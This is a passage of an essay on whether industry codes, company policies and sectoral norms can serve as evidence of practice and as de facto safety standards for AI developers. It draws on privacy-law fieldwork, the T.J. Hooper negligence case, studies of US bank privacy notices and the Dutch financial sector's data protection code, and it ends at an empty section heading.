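# Industry codes and sectoral norms as de facto safety standards in AI development

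## What laws, codes and company policies can show about practice

An industry code is a set of written rules that the companies of a sector draft, by themselves or with others, and that members agree to follow. A sectoral norm is a practice that most companies in a sector follow or expect of each other, whether or not anyone has written it down. Banks, insurers and payment companies have had both for decades. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now have some too, and governments, customers and courts will have to decide how much weight to give them.

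The problem is most pressing with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Someone who wants to know how one of these companies deals with a model that could help an intruder break into computer networks can read statutes, the company's own policy, pledges its executives made to governments, and perhaps an industry code. To learn what the company actually did, they would also need to know which tests the staff ran, how long they had, who saw the results, and whether anyone held back a release because of them.

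The documents come from different hands and get their force, where they have any, from different places.

| Document | Definition | Where its force comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Formal law | Statutes, regulations and court rulings | Binds a company whether or not it agrees |
| Safety framework | A document in which one AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them | The developer's own resolve, unless a law or contract refers to the framework |
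| Pledge | A promise that companies make to a government, usually in public | Reputation and the government's goodwill |
| Industry code | Written rules that a sector's companies draft or help to draft | The members' agreement, plus whatever penalty the code or a regulator attaches |
| Binding corporate rules (BCRs) | The data protection rules of one corporate group, which a European regulator has approved | Legally binding on every company in the group |

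Three questions apply to any law, code or company policy. Does it describe what the company does? Does it bind the company, so that someone can hold the company liable for a breach? Does the company act differently because of it?

A law, code or policy may restrict conduct, describe it in a form that outsiders can check, or change it, and doing one of these is poor evidence that it does the others. The notices that American banks must send customers about how they share personal data forbid very little, but outsiders can check them against what the banks do. A statute can bind thousands of companies and change the conduct of few if the agency in charge lacks the money or the will to bring cases. Safety frameworks are hard to use as descriptions of practice, even when they are honest, because much of the text consists of conditional promises. A developer that promises to lock down a model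 once it reaches some level of capability has not yet described any conduct, and until a model reaches that level, only the tests the developer runs can be compared with the text.

### On the books and on the ground

Scholars have studied the gap between such documents and conduct most closely in the field of privacy. In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of seven American companies. They had no privacy policy in several important areas, and they often ignored the policies they did have. Executives left the matter to mid-level managers, one of whom told Smith that they usually did not know the right answer and would "just try something." Smith blamed the ambiguity of American law and proposed a more European approach, with one set of principles, industry codes based on them, and a government board.

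For the next fifteen years nobody repeated Smith's study. Scholars compared statutes instead, and the United States, with its separate laws for credit records, health records and video rentals, did badly against the European Union's comprehensive Data Protection Directive of 1995. In a 2011 article, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, accepted this comparison as a largely accurate account of the law "on the books". They objected that it left out privacy "on the ground", meaning how corporations actually manage privacy and what motivates them. (The American jurist Roscoe Pound had drawn a similar distinction in 1910 between law in books and law in action.) Bamberger and Mulligan wanted to explain why American companies had appointed chief privacy officers and bought privacy audits even though Congress had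 passed no general privacy statute since Smith's study. By 2013 the officers' professional association had over 12,000 members.

Bamberger and Mulligan therefore asked the officers themselves. *Privacy in Europe*, a 2013 article from the same project, describes the method. Academics, practising lawyers, advocacy groups, regulators and journalists named the corporate privacy chiefs to whom others in the field looked for best practice. Bamberger and Mulligan then interviewed those people, mostly face to face, for an hour and a half or more, and read organisation charts, process documents and training materials. Between 2008 and 2012 the project ran to more than sixty interviews in North America and Europe, a total that seems to include regulators and outside lawyers. The legal scholar Ari Waldman, who has tested their account against his own fieldwork, puts the American core at "nine leading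 privacy professionals" at multinational corporations in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Bamberger and Mulligan wanted to know what the leaders did, on the theory that others would follow, and did not intend the answers to generalise to companies at large.

The American officers agreed closely on what drove their work. Statutes set a minimum. One officer said that "the law in privacy will only get you so far", and rules about notice and consent gave no answer when a product team wanted to reuse data that customers had provided for another purpose. All of the officers mentioned customers' expectations, and several equated privacy with trust. Bamberger and Mulligan identified several outside pressures behind this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had begun to bring privacy cases under its broad power against unfair and deceptive practices. Some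 forty-five states had passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data has leaked. Journalists and advocates had taken an interest. The officers had also become a profession whose members compared notes, and they spent about half their time with people outside the company.

The officers also described the privacy programs they had built. A privacy chief was senior enough to speak to the board, and trained staff worked inside the business units, where they could catch problems while products were still being designed. One company had 20 people who worked only on privacy and 300 more who handled it alongside other duties; another had 30 to 40 full-time and 400 part-time.

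The European interviews, which Bamberger and Mulligan carried out from 2010 to 2012, make the stronger case against inferring practice from a statute. Germany, Spain and France all had to implement the same 1995 directive, but only the German companies resembled the American leaders, with a senior data protection officer and expertise spread through the business. Spanish and French companies concentrated on registering databases and filing reports, and the expertise sat with the regulator. The project's book, *Privacy on the Ground*, came out in 2015 and in paperback in 2024. According to the publisher's summary (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2024), the countries with the more ambiguous rules, Germany and the United States, had the strongest corporate privacy management.

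The evidence seems to support well the claim that companies can behave this differently under a single directive, though each country wrote its own implementing statute, so the companies were not under identical law. A handful of countries is not enough to show that vague law leads to better practice than precise law, especially when those countries also differ in their labour relations, press and regulators' habits. "Strong" here refers to management, meaning seniority, staff and checkpoints in product design. Nobody counted how often the companies misused people's data. Bamberger and Mulligan themselves called the lessons of the 2013 article tentative.

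### What the engineers said

*Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman 2018) examined whether the officers' outlook had reached the people who write the code, as it should have if it governed practice. Over sixteen months in 2016 and 2017, Waldman interviewed nearly eighty technologists at companies ranging from start-ups to Google and Facebook. The article draws on interviews with forty people, including fourteen lawyers at private firms. The rest were technologists at high technology companies.

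The engineers' idea of privacy was much narrower than the privacy officers'. "What does the word 'privacy' mean? I don't know," said an engineer at a fitness technology company. Those who had an answer mostly took privacy to mean telling users what would happen to their data, or encrypting it; nine said outright that privacy was encryption. Almost all the lawyers, who draft the privacy notices that users see, took it to mean notice. A senior partner in New York said that "privacy is whatever the law says it is."

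The procedures had not reached the engineers either. Many knew of no checklist or assessment tool for privacy, and one who had worked at a large sharing-economy company was sure he would have heard of one if it had existed. Eleven people remembered privacy coming up only during their induction, in one case as a five-minute video. At start-ups, privacy problems went into the engineering queue and ranked below speed and functionality. The Google interviews are the most informative, because Google had the arrangement that the privacy officers recommended, a specialist team whose members were supposed to work alongside product designers. But former employees recalled that the team cleared products at the end of the process and mainly wanted to know whether an outsider could hack them. One remembered his manager saying, "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead."

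Waldman says that the officers' vision had yet to be fully realised, not that Bamberger and Mulligan were wrong. He makes no stronger claims for his sample than they made for theirs. He found about a third of his interviewees through chains of acquaintance, which tend to select similar people, and others by approaching strangers at conferences.

The two samples are not quite enough to conclude that people at the top of a company describe the policy and people at the bottom describe the practice. Nobody matched an officer with an engineer from the same company in the same year. Bamberger and Mulligan did talk to engineers at the same firms as the officers, as they told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove in an interview on his blog, but those firms had a reputation for leading the field. Part of the difference may therefore lie between the best companies and ordinary ones. Engineers also have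 blind spots. A lawyer may have blocked a feature before the engineer heard of it, and an engineer who has never seen a checklist cannot say whether a colleague fills one in. A privacy chief knows the budget, the reporting lines and the reasons behind a rule, but has strong professional motives to believe that the rule works.

These doubts do not overturn the finding that a company can have a good policy, a sincere officer and a well-staffed department while the people who make the product have hardly heard of any of them. Studying a frontier developer through its head of safety has the same limitation as interviewing privacy chiefs, so researchers should also ask the people who run the tests when they last opened the framework.

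In both sets of interviews, enforcement against a particular company seems to have changed practice where the general text of the law had not. Some of the officers owed their jobs to FTC cases against their employers, and Waldman found that companies that had been through strong regulatory intervention were better at incorporating privacy into design.

### Which evidence deserves more weight

Outsiders can observe what a company does through disclosure, interviews, external audits, official investigations and incidents. Disclosure is what the company itself publishes about its practice. In an external audit, an outside body with access to internal records checks the company's conduct against stated rules. The company has the most control over what outsiders learn from disclosure, followed by interviews, external audits, investigations and incidents.

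Disclosure ranks lowest because the company chooses both the facts and the words. Even an accurate disclosure can be unclear. Waldman reports an experiment by Joel Reidenberg and colleagues in which ordinary internet users misunderstood privacy policies and even experts could not agree on what certain terms meant. If experts cannot agree on what a sentence commits a company to, they cannot check whether the company has complied.

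Interviews do better, especially when the speaker can stay anonymous, as all but one of Waldman's interviewees chose to do in some form. Of the five, only interviews reliably reveal motives. For AI, they are sometimes the only evidence available. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by the Oxford researchers Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi, draws on interviews with fifty experts on AI standards, partly because no public data exists on which companies have adopted which standard.

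In an external audit, the company no longer decides which records count, but the weakness is in the rules the auditor checks against. If the rules require only that the company hold training sessions and keep a file, it can pass without the auditor learning anything about how it treats people's data. Waldman's 2020 article counts such audits, along with ineffective training and paper trails, among the "symbols of compliance" that substitute for protection.

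An investigator starts from a suspicion and can usually compel answers. In 2014 the FTC brought a complaint against Snapchat, a messaging app that had attracted users with pictures that vanish after a few seconds. The complaint alleged that recipients could keep the pictures in several ways, that until October 2013 the app stored videos in an unprotected part of the recipient's phone, and that outside applications could connect to the service and download what passed through it. These are an agency's allegations, not a court's findings, but anyone could examine the software they describe. No statute had required Snapchat to promise vanishing pictures, but once it did, the FTC could enforce the promise under the law against deceptive practices. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that misdescribes its safety testing to customers.

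Incidents rank highest as evidence of practice because nobody in the company chose to reveal them. When the game Pokémon Go came out in 2016, players who signed in through Google unknowingly gave it full access to their Google accounts. The developers called this an error, and it may well have been one. Either way, the incident showed that whatever review took place before the release had missed the problem, which no policy document would have revealed. But an incident is a single failure, and it usually takes an investigation to establish whether it was typical. Incident counts are even less reliable, since a company that looks carefully for its own failures will find more of them than one that does not look. A record with no known incidents does not prove much either, because companies have not always had to disclose them. Before states passed breach notification laws, American companies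 could lose customers' data and tell no one.

### How a norm becomes the expected level of care

A norm can matter a great deal even if it describes practice inaccurately, because others may start to judge companies by it. A de facto standard is a norm that companies, auditors, customers or courts treat as the expected level of care, although no law requires it.

The plainest way to make a code binding is to write it into a customer's terms of purchase, so that a breach of the code is a breach of contract. Where the customer is a government or a very large firm, its procurement terms can reach an entire supply chain. Roberts and Ziosi, borrowing the term from an earlier author, call it the "New Walmart Effect" when a few dominant buyers demand certification and their suppliers comply. They suspect that it will work less well for AI, because buyers in every sector use the same general-purpose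 models and no group of them dominates. An insurer can apply similar pressure before anything has gone wrong, by making the code a condition of cover or by charging more to companies that ignore it.

Regulators can influence practice across an industry through single cases. An FTC settlement binds one company, but privacy officers told Bamberger and Mulligan that they tracked all of the settlements, along with the agency's other statements, and adjusted their own programmes. Lawyers now speak of a "common law" of privacy that the agency built up in this way.

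A legislature can deliberately make a voluntary code a de facto standard by creating a safe harbour, a rule that treats a company as compliant with a law if it follows an approved code or form. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC will be presumed to conform to the Act. The standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them must prove its compliance by other means, which for most will be reason enough to adopt them. The danger is that a company can comply on paper without providing the protection the law intends. From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from Europe under an arrangement called Safe Harbor if they self-certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2015 for failing to protect Europeans' data adequately.

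Roberts and Ziosi's interviews suggest that AI has not got far along any of these routes. Companies had begun to use one international standard, on how an organisation manages AI, but take-up of the rest was low. This was partly because industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and government AI safety institutes were putting out competing guidance that overlapped with the formal standards. Roberts and Ziosi would leave the newest technical questions to such bodies and keep the formal standards to "trailing-edge" matters, where a consensus already exists. That is sensible, but a standard written only after consensus forms will describe practice fairly well without doing much to change it.

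The last way a sectoral norm can become a de facto standard is through the courts, without anyone planning it. Negligence law makes people liable for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. If no statute defines reasonable care, the parties present evidence of what others in the industry usually do, which lawyers call custom.

A famous decision about tugboats addressed how far custom should count. Two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Hampton Roads, Virginia, with barges in tow. Stations along the coast broadcast forecasts of bad weather on 8 March, and on 9 March the storm broke and two barges sank. According to the trial court's ruling, the S.D.N.Y.'s *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the cargo owners argued that the tugs were unseaworthy because they had no effective radio sets. The casebook summary in H2O's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) adds that the owners offered evidence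 that the captains would have turned back had they heard the forecasts.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the tug owner's best point was that hardly anyone supplied radios. The Second Circuit agreed on the fact. In the text of the opinion reprinted by the economist Jim Whitney, the court found that "one line alone did it", while the rest relied on their crews' private sets, which were "partly a toy" and did not work on this voyage. The court still held the tugs unseaworthy. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that common prudence is never strictly its measure, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts must decide what care requires, and that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." American courts went on quoting the passage, for instance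 in litigation over a train derailment in Ohio in 1999, as the list of later cases in Go Syfert's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) shows.

Industry custom is evidence of due care, but it does not settle whether a company was careful enough. If most companies in a sector take a precaution, one that skipped it will be expected to explain why. If most skip it, the defendant can cite that in its defense, and the injured party has to persuade a judge or jury that the whole industry was careless. A weak custom can therefore lead a court to accept a lower standard than it would have set without evidence of custom.

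Judges may lean on custom more than Hand's rule allows. Waldman's 2020 article draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on American employment discrimination law. Companies responded to the Civil Rights Act with training sessions, written policies and diversity offices, many of them ineffective. Judges then came to accept their existence as evidence that a company had obeyed the Act. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning ends up coming from the companies it is meant to govern. Waldman argues that the same is happening to privacy law. If he is right, an industry code could become a de facto standard because courts had nothing else that resembled one, whether or not anybody's conduct had changed.

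The tugboat case was also easier than most. The court could say that an adequate radio cost little, was reasonably reliable and was "obviously" a great protection to the barges. A developer in court for not running a test would dispute all three points, with better grounds than the tug owner had. The detail most likely to apply to AI is that one shipping line did fit radios. This showed that the precaution was practical, so the other companies' usual practice was a weak defence.

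## What US banks' standard privacy notices revealed

A court that wants to compare a company with the rest of its industry first has to find out what the industry does. This is easier in American banking than in most industries, because a federal law makes banks tell their customers how they share personal data, and since 2009 thousands of banks have done so on the same two-page form. Researchers have used software to collect and compare the forms, showing how much companies under one law differ in what they report doing.

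### What the law demands

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 mainly changed the structure of finance. American law had largely kept banking, insurance and securities apart since the 1930s, and the Act allowed a single holding company to own all three. Companies in such a large group could share personal data with each other, so Congress added privacy provisions. Peter Swire, a law professor, had worked on them as the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, and he explained them in *The Surprising Virtues of the New Financial Privacy Law* (2002). He later sent that article to the regulators with his *Comment on Interagency Proposal to Consider Alternative Forms of Privacy Notices* (2004).

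As passed, the Act required a bank to give each customer a "clear and conspicuous" notice of its privacy policies at the start of the relationship and at least once a year after that. The notice had to cover sharing with affiliates (companies under the same ownership or control as the bank) and nonaffiliates (all other companies). Before a bank gives personal data to a nonaffiliate, it must give the customer a chance to opt out. The Act gives customers no right to opt out of sharing with affiliates, but an older statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires an opt-out when affiliates receive information about a customer's creditworthiness or use the data to market to the customer.

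The right to opt out has exceptions. For example, a bank does not have to notify customers or let them opt out when it shares their data with its auditors or uses it to prevent fraud. The exception that matters most here is joint marketing, in which a bank gives customers' data to another financial institution so that the two can sell products together. Customers cannot opt out of this. The only conditions are that the bank discloses that it may share the data this way and that the partner agrees by contract to keep the data confidential.

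Swire wanted Congress to repeal the joint marketing exception. The bill the House of Representatives passed in June 1999 did not contain it. Under that bill, Citibank could have sold insurance through an affiliate without offering an opt-out, while a small bank that sold an outside insurer's policies under its own name would have had to offer one. Negotiators added the exception to put small banks on an equal footing with large ones, but Swire complained that the largest institutions were soon using it heavily. He cited a summer 2000 survey of 100 leading online financial institutions by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. Forty-four stated that they did not share data with outsiders as the Act defined it, yet 30 of the 44 reserved the right to share it with joint marketing partners.

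### One form for every bank

The first notices went out in 2001, and probably few customers understood them. Hochhauser, in *Lost in the Fine Print*, scored 60 of them for readability and found none better than "difficult". Anton, Earp and colleagues (2004), in *Financial Privacy Policies and the Need for Standardization*, reviewed 40 online policy documents from nine financial institutions and judged their compliance with the law and existing standards questionable at best. Kleimann Communication Group's *Evolution of a Prototype Financial Privacy Notice* (2006) describes a later project to design a shorter notice. In December 2009 eight federal agencies released a model form.

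Banks don't have to use the form, but those that do can rely on it as a safe harbour for the disclosures the Act requires, which is probably the main reason so many adopted it.

The central part of the form is a table of seven reasons for sharing personal data. For each reason, the bank states whether it shares data and whether the customer can limit the sharing. It may answer only "Yes", "No" or "We don't share".

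*Are They Actually Any Different* (Cranor, Idouchi and colleagues, 2013) lists how eleven credit card companies filled in the row "For joint marketing with other financial companies" in the standard notice. Chase shared customers' information and gave them no way to limit it. Barclays shared it but let customers opt out, though the law did not require this. Wells Fargo did not share for this purpose. All three practices are lawful, and a customer who cares about the matter can choose between the companies in a few seconds. The law does require an opt-out for the last row, "For nonaffiliates to market to you". Chase shared for that purpose too and offered one. If it had answered that it shared but that customers could not limit the sharing, its own notice would have described a breach of the law.

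### Reading 3,422 notices

In February 2013, Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University started from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's directory of 7,072 institutions, 6,701 of which had a web domain. The model form always carries the heading "What does [name] do with your personal information?", so their program searched Google for that question with each bank's name filled in, limited the search to the bank's own site, and downloaded 52,564 files from the first pages of results. The team chose 25 phrases that every copy of the form should contain and kept files with at least 21 of them, which left notices for 3,441 institutions. They removed 19 because the name on the notice belonged to another bank with the same domain, leaving 3,422.

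A parser then extracted the answers. When the team checked 50 notices by hand, the parser had read the whole sharing table correctly in 45 and missed one or two rows in each of the other five. The collection covers only about half of the institutions with a web domain and leaves out banks that wrote their own notices or posted the form as an image, so it is not a random sample of American banks.

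The team separately looked at a *Forbes* list of the 100 largest publicly traded banks and obtained readable forms for 73. The percentages below are the shares of institutions that reported sharing data for each reason, whether or not they offered an opt-out.

| Reason for sharing | Must the bank offer an opt-out? | All: shares, opt-out offered | All: shares, no opt-out | 73 large banks: shares, opt-out offered | 73 large banks: shares, no opt-out |
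|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's everyday business | No | 0.1% | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |
| The bank's own marketing | No | 2.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 80.8% |
| Joint marketing | No | 2.6% | 22.4% | 12.3% | 52.1% |
| Affiliates' everyday business: transactions | No | 1.6% | 19.7% | 11.0% | 69.9% |
| Affiliates' everyday business: creditworthiness | Yes | 8.1% | 0.6% | 65.8% | 0% |
| Affiliates' marketing | Yes | 9.8% | 0.1% | 64.4% | 0% |
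| Nonaffiliates' marketing | Yes | 3.2% | 0.1% | 17.8% | 1.4% |

The percentages for all institutions seem to use a base of about 3,342 rather than 3,422. The 748 institutions that shared for joint marketing with no opt-out would be 21.9% of the full count. The article also gives 9.8% and 64.4% as the shares of institutions that let affiliates market to customers without an opt-out, but in its tables both figures are for institutions that offered one. Only four institutions overall, and none of the 73 large banks, reported sharing for that purpose without an opt-out. The large banks did share more, but they offered the opt-out the law requires.

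About three quarters of the institutions stated that they did not share data for joint marketing, although the law allowed it without customers' consent. Only 35.6% of the large banks did not share. Swire therefore seems to have been right that an exception meant for small banks had come to be used mainly by large ones. The regressions are consistent with this. With other characteristics held constant, institutions with branches in more than one state had 2.3 times the odds of sharing for joint marketing. Line of business did not explain the differences, since 22% of mortgage lenders shared for joint marketing with no opt-out and 76% did not share for it.

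The legal minimum was a poor guide to how much banks shared, but a good guide to whether customers could opt out. In the three rows of the notice where the law requires an opt-out, institutions reported sharing in 733 cases and offered the opt-out in 706 of them. In the rows for the bank's own marketing, joint marketing and affiliates' use of transaction data, where an opt-out is optional, they reported sharing in 3,528 cases and offered one in only 223.

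A stricter legal minimum may also reduce some kinds of sharing. California has its own financial privacy law, which requires explicit consent for some sharing of data for marketing. The odds that an institution shared data for joint marketing seem to have been less than half as high in California as elsewhere, but Californian institutions were more likely to share transaction data with affiliates.

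### Twenty-four banks that reported breaking the law

In 24 cases, institutions' own notices described conduct that appeared to be illegal. Nineteen shared information about creditworthiness with affiliates and told customers that they could not limit it. Four did the same with affiliates' marketing and four with nonaffiliates' marketing, and three institutions appeared on two of these lists. Cranor and colleagues checked by hand that the parser had read each notice correctly. (One of the 73 large banks also appears in the tables as sharing with nonaffiliates without an opt-out. It is not among the 24, so it may be a parsing error.)

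Some of the 24 may have broken no law and simply filled in the form wrongly. Mistakes were fairly common. Fifteen banks gave contradictory answers, saying "Yes" to whether they shared data for some purpose and "We don't share" to whether the customer could limit it. Even so, a bank whose notice is wrong has misinformed its customers about their rights. Cranor and colleagues asked why regulators had not already found these cases, when a few academics with a web crawler and no power to demand documents could do so quickly.

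A standard form makes this possible because a bank has to answer every required question, even when the answer is "No". Most other privacy policies do not mention what the company does not do, and people who score AI companies from their disclosures have to decide how to interpret an omission. An outsider can compare each answer in the bank's table with the legal requirement for that row. Three members of the team later extended the survey to 6,191 notices. Their results, published in 2016, again showed large differences between institutions of the same type.

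### Did writing the notices change the banks?

Swire thought that the notices did most of their good while institutions were preparing them. According to the official *Summary of Presentation by Peter Swire* (2004), he told regulators that financial institutions had to examine their information practices for the first time and found "a disconnect between what they actually did and what they thought they did". To write an accurate notice, an institution had to trace which departments passed data to whom. In his 2002 article, he argued that many institutions discovered practices that they then decided to change, and that they put someone in charge of privacy. This benefit did not depend on customers opting out, and few did. The commonly cited figure was 5%, and some estimates were below 1%.

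He compared the Act to an environmental law that prevents large toxic spills but does little about small leaks. His example of a large spill was U.S. Bank giving a telemarketing company detailed records of hundreds of thousands of customers without telling them. A transfer on that scale becomes dangerous for a bank once it has to make promises about data that the authorities can enforce, although much ordinary sharing continues.

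This is plausible, but Swire's evidence was mostly his conversations with people in the industry. His one public example was Bank of America, which had decided to stop sharing customers' data with third parties even where customers could opt out. In Cranor and colleagues' 2013 tables, however, Bank of America reports sharing data with nonaffiliates for their marketing, subject to an opt-out. Either the decision had not lasted or the bank was reserving a right it did not use. Swire also cited a newspaper report that the number of chief privacy officers had risen from none to 75 in two years. But the companies he named from the press coverage were Microsoft, IBM and AT&T, so the Act can hardly have been the only cause. The privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan later interviewed gave several other causes.

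*An Evaluation of the Effect of US Financial Privacy Legislation* (Sheng and Cranor, 2006) compared the online privacy policies of 50 financial companies between 1999 and 2005, using ten retailers that no federal privacy law covered as a control group. The financial companies' notices became more complete, a real improvement given that regulators had found before the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act that only 40% of financial institutions' websites posted a privacy policy. But the study found no significant change in the choices that companies offered their customers. Large banks and card companies complied minimally, shared extensively with affiliates and used the Act's exceptions to share with others. Customers tended to get worse choices about third-party sharing from financial companies than from the unregulated retailers.

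Swire's account and this finding can both be true. A bank that discovered in 2000 that one of its departments was selling customer lists, and stopped it, would probably never have mentioned the practice in a published policy, so a comparison of policies could not detect the change. Cranor and colleagues, summarising the 2006 study, add that sharing increased after the Act. That counts against Swire's account, but some of the increase may be sharing that companies had done before and not disclosed. At most, the evidence supports the claim that writing the notices removed some of the worst practices early on. If writing them had made banks more reluctant to share data in general, some sign of it should have appeared in their policies by 2005.

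### What a notice leaves out

Swire wanted banks to publish a short notice for customers and a long one for enforcement. He wrote that a short notice alone would prompt much less self-scrutiny and would be too general for anyone to hold violators to it. The 24 institutions show that he was too pessimistic about whether violators could be held to a short notice, at least for the seven rows of the table. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on self-scrutiny. But many banks used the short 2009 model form alone, as he had feared. Of 50 institutions whose websites Cranor and colleagues visited, only 19 had a separate online privacy policy.

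The form reveals little outside the table. To state what types of personal information it collects, a bank must list "Social Security number" and exactly five more items from a list of 23. A bank that collects all 23 looks the same as a bank that collects six. Banks also state when they collect data by choosing five occasions from a list of 34. The five most common answers were the first five on the regulators' list. Banks seem to have copied from the top, so these answers are not evidence of any bank's practice.

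*Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (Xian, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of about 2,070 of the largest American banks, collected between October 2024 and January 2025. The standard notice was still in general use, and the rate of apparent non-compliance was lower than in 2013. Of 2,002 notices, 43.9% disclosed joint marketing, compared with 25% in 2013 (counting institutions with and without an opt-out). This does not show that sharing has grown, because the newer study covered only banks with more than $300 million in assets, and larger banks share more.

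Of the banks, 45.3% had more than one privacy policy, typically an extra one for the website, the mobile app or California's consumer privacy law. Among those banks, 55.2% denied in the standard notice that they shared data with third parties for marketing but disclosed such sharing in another document. Much of this may be lawful, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers data connected with financial products and services, but not a record of which pages somebody visited on the bank's website. A bank can therefore truthfully answer "No" on the form while advertising companies track visitors to its site. Customers who read only the standard notice would get a wrong idea of what the bank does.

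Xian and colleagues also loaded each bank's website in a browser and recorded third-party cookies, small files that let an outside company recognise a visitor. On 1,252 sites, about 60%, they found cookies from domains on a list of known advertising trackers, and some of those banks had not disclosed the practice in any policy. This test does not rely on banks' own statements, but it can detect only data sharing that passes through a visitor's browser.

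Outsiders cannot test the joint marketing row in the same way. A "Yes" does not show how many customers' records the bank sent, who received them or what the recipient did next. Swire noted that the Act lets a marketing partner reuse the data for its own purposes. A "No" may be wrong because another department never told the person who filled in the form about the sharing, and someone would have to go through the bank's own records to find the error.

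## The Dutch banks' and insurers' data protection code

From 1989, Dutch law let each sector draft its own detailed privacy rules, and banks and insurers were among those that did. At least one industry voluntarily opened its files to the regulator because it wanted approval for a privacy code.

In *Going Dutch?* (2013), the American law professor Dennis Hirsch studied this system because the White House and three bills in Congress were proposing something similar for the United States. In the spring of 2010 he interviewed 26 Dutch regulators, industry representatives, privacy advocates and academics. He examined in depth the codes of banks, pharmaceutical companies, direct marketers, private investigators, and trade information bureaus, which rate people's credit and help to trace debtors. The regulator let him interview only one serving official, so most of his account of its side comes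 from five former employees. Many of the people he met had written or negotiated the codes and had reason to think well of them, so their criticisms are more credible than their praise.

### A vague law and a small regulator

The Personal Data Protection Act of 2000 followed the Law on Personal Data Files of 1989 and implemented the EU's 1995 directive. Both laws set broad principles. A company could use personal data for the purpose it had collected them for, or for a "compatible" one. Under the 2000 Act it could keep the data no longer than necessary, and it needed one of six justifications, such as the customer's consent. The Act listed some factors for deciding whether two purposes were compatible, but they were nearly as general as the principle. The regulator could not issue binding rules on such questions, and it had only about 70 employees, by one former official's count.

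The Act left the detail to trade associations. An association that adequately represented its sector could draft a code and ask the regulator to declare that the code properly implemented the Act. The regulator published a draft decision and gave outsiders six weeks to comment before making a final one. Approval lasted five years, during which the code was a safe harbour with the regulator, but the regulator treated a signatory's breach of the code as a breach of the Act. Courts could still interpret the Act differently.

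The 2000 Act gave the regulator 13 weeks to reach a draft decision. Some codes needed only two or three meetings, but others needed ten or twenty over three or four years, so associations negotiated informally with the regulator and applied once they had a deal. By the time outsiders could comment, the regulator was committed to the text, and few did. The 1989 law had required associations to consult representatives of the people whose data they held, but the associations could not find enough organised groups, and the 2000 Act dropped the requirement. A foundation for psychotherapists and psychiatrists did respond to the health insurers' draft. The regulator, the College bescherming persoonsgegevens (2012), recorded the foundation's objection that the draft was not an independent code and wrongly applied parts of the banks' and insurers' code directly to health insurers.

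Hirsch counts codes for twenty sectors. Seventeen date from 2010 or earlier, and three of those cover banks and insurers, which first had separate codes and then a joint one. Most codes expired after their first five years, and some sectors then took years to agree on a replacement. Hirsch found that neither side wanted to reopen an exhausting negotiation once it was finished, although supporters of codes, including the Dutch officials who chose them, had expected codes to keep up with technology better than government rules.

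Industry took part mainly because the Act already applied to it and the Act's requirements were unclear. Trade information bureaus and direct marketers also hoped to prevent stricter legislation.

### What the financial code settled

The bankers' association publicly presented its first code as a finished text, then took about five years to agree on it with the regulator, which approved it in 1995. The insurers' code followed in 1998 and the joint Code of Conduct for the Processing of Personal Data by Financial Institutions in 2003. The joint code lapsed in January 2008. According to the decision of the College bescherming persoonsgegevens (2010), the two associations applied for approval of a new version on 13 July 2009. They received approval in April 2010.

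The insurers' association, the Verbond van Verzekeraars, published the 2010 text in English as *Code of Conduct for the Processing of Personal Data by Financial Institutions*. Jan Berkvens, a lawyer at Rabobank who led the drafting for the banks, told Hirsch that the Act required a company to have a purpose for holding data, and the code specified the purposes. The Act did not mention cameras or recorded telephone calls. Under the code, a bank may record calls to settle disputes over what somebody said, investigate fraud, check the quality of its service and train staff. It must put up signs where it films people, but may use a hidden camera to investigate crimes or breaches of company rules. An insurer may ask applicants about a criminal record, but only for the previous eight years.

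Hirsch illustrates the vagueness of the Act by asking whether a company that owns both a bank and an insurer may use what it knows about the bank's customers to sell them insurance. The code lets every company in a group approach a customer for marketing, if the group has made clear to the customer that the companies belong together and otherwise complies with the Act. The customer may object at any time, free of charge.

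Outsiders could check whether an institution follows rules like these, but other parts of the code are as open-ended as the Act. A former official told Hirsch that codes fill gaps such as how long a company may store data, yet the financial code's article on storage leaves each institution to set the period. Another article lets an institution set aside several duties, including the duty to tell people what it does with their data, for "urgent reasons", which can include its own reputation.

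According to Hirsch, banks had been warning each other about customers who had behaved fraudulently, but the Act restricted the sharing of personal data with third parties. During the negotiations, the regulator's staff said they would accept the practice if only each bank's security staff could see the data, and the two sides wrote this condition into the 2003 code. By 2010 the text had become harder to follow. Each institution's security department, or another department with that task, kept an incident register, and a separate protocol set the criteria for entering someone in it. One article excluded the security department's incident registration from the code, while another applied the code to the register. Someone a bank had listed for fraud could not have told from these two articles whether the code protected them.

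The other clause concerned marketing. Banks wanted to analyse their customer data to find out what kind of person might buy a product, and there was disagreement over whether this was compatible with the purpose of providing banking services. According to Berkvens, the argument ended when the regulator explained that its main concern was to stop banks building profiles of individuals, and the banks explained that they needed only profiles of groups. The code therefore treats analysing data to draw up group profiles as statistical work, which is compatible with any original purpose as long as the bank takes steps to ensure the data is used for nothing else.

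Hirsch presents this as a good example of joint problem solving, and it probably was, but the clause restrains banks less than his account suggests because the aggregate rule governs only one kind of analysis. The next article of the 2010 code lets a bank use the data in a customer's payment orders to offer that customer financial products from its corporate group until the customer asks it to stop. Using data on matters such as health or religion requires explicit consent. A bank that noticed a customer's regular payments to a rival insurer could apparently write to offer its own policy, without using any group profile.

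### What negotiation revealed to the regulator

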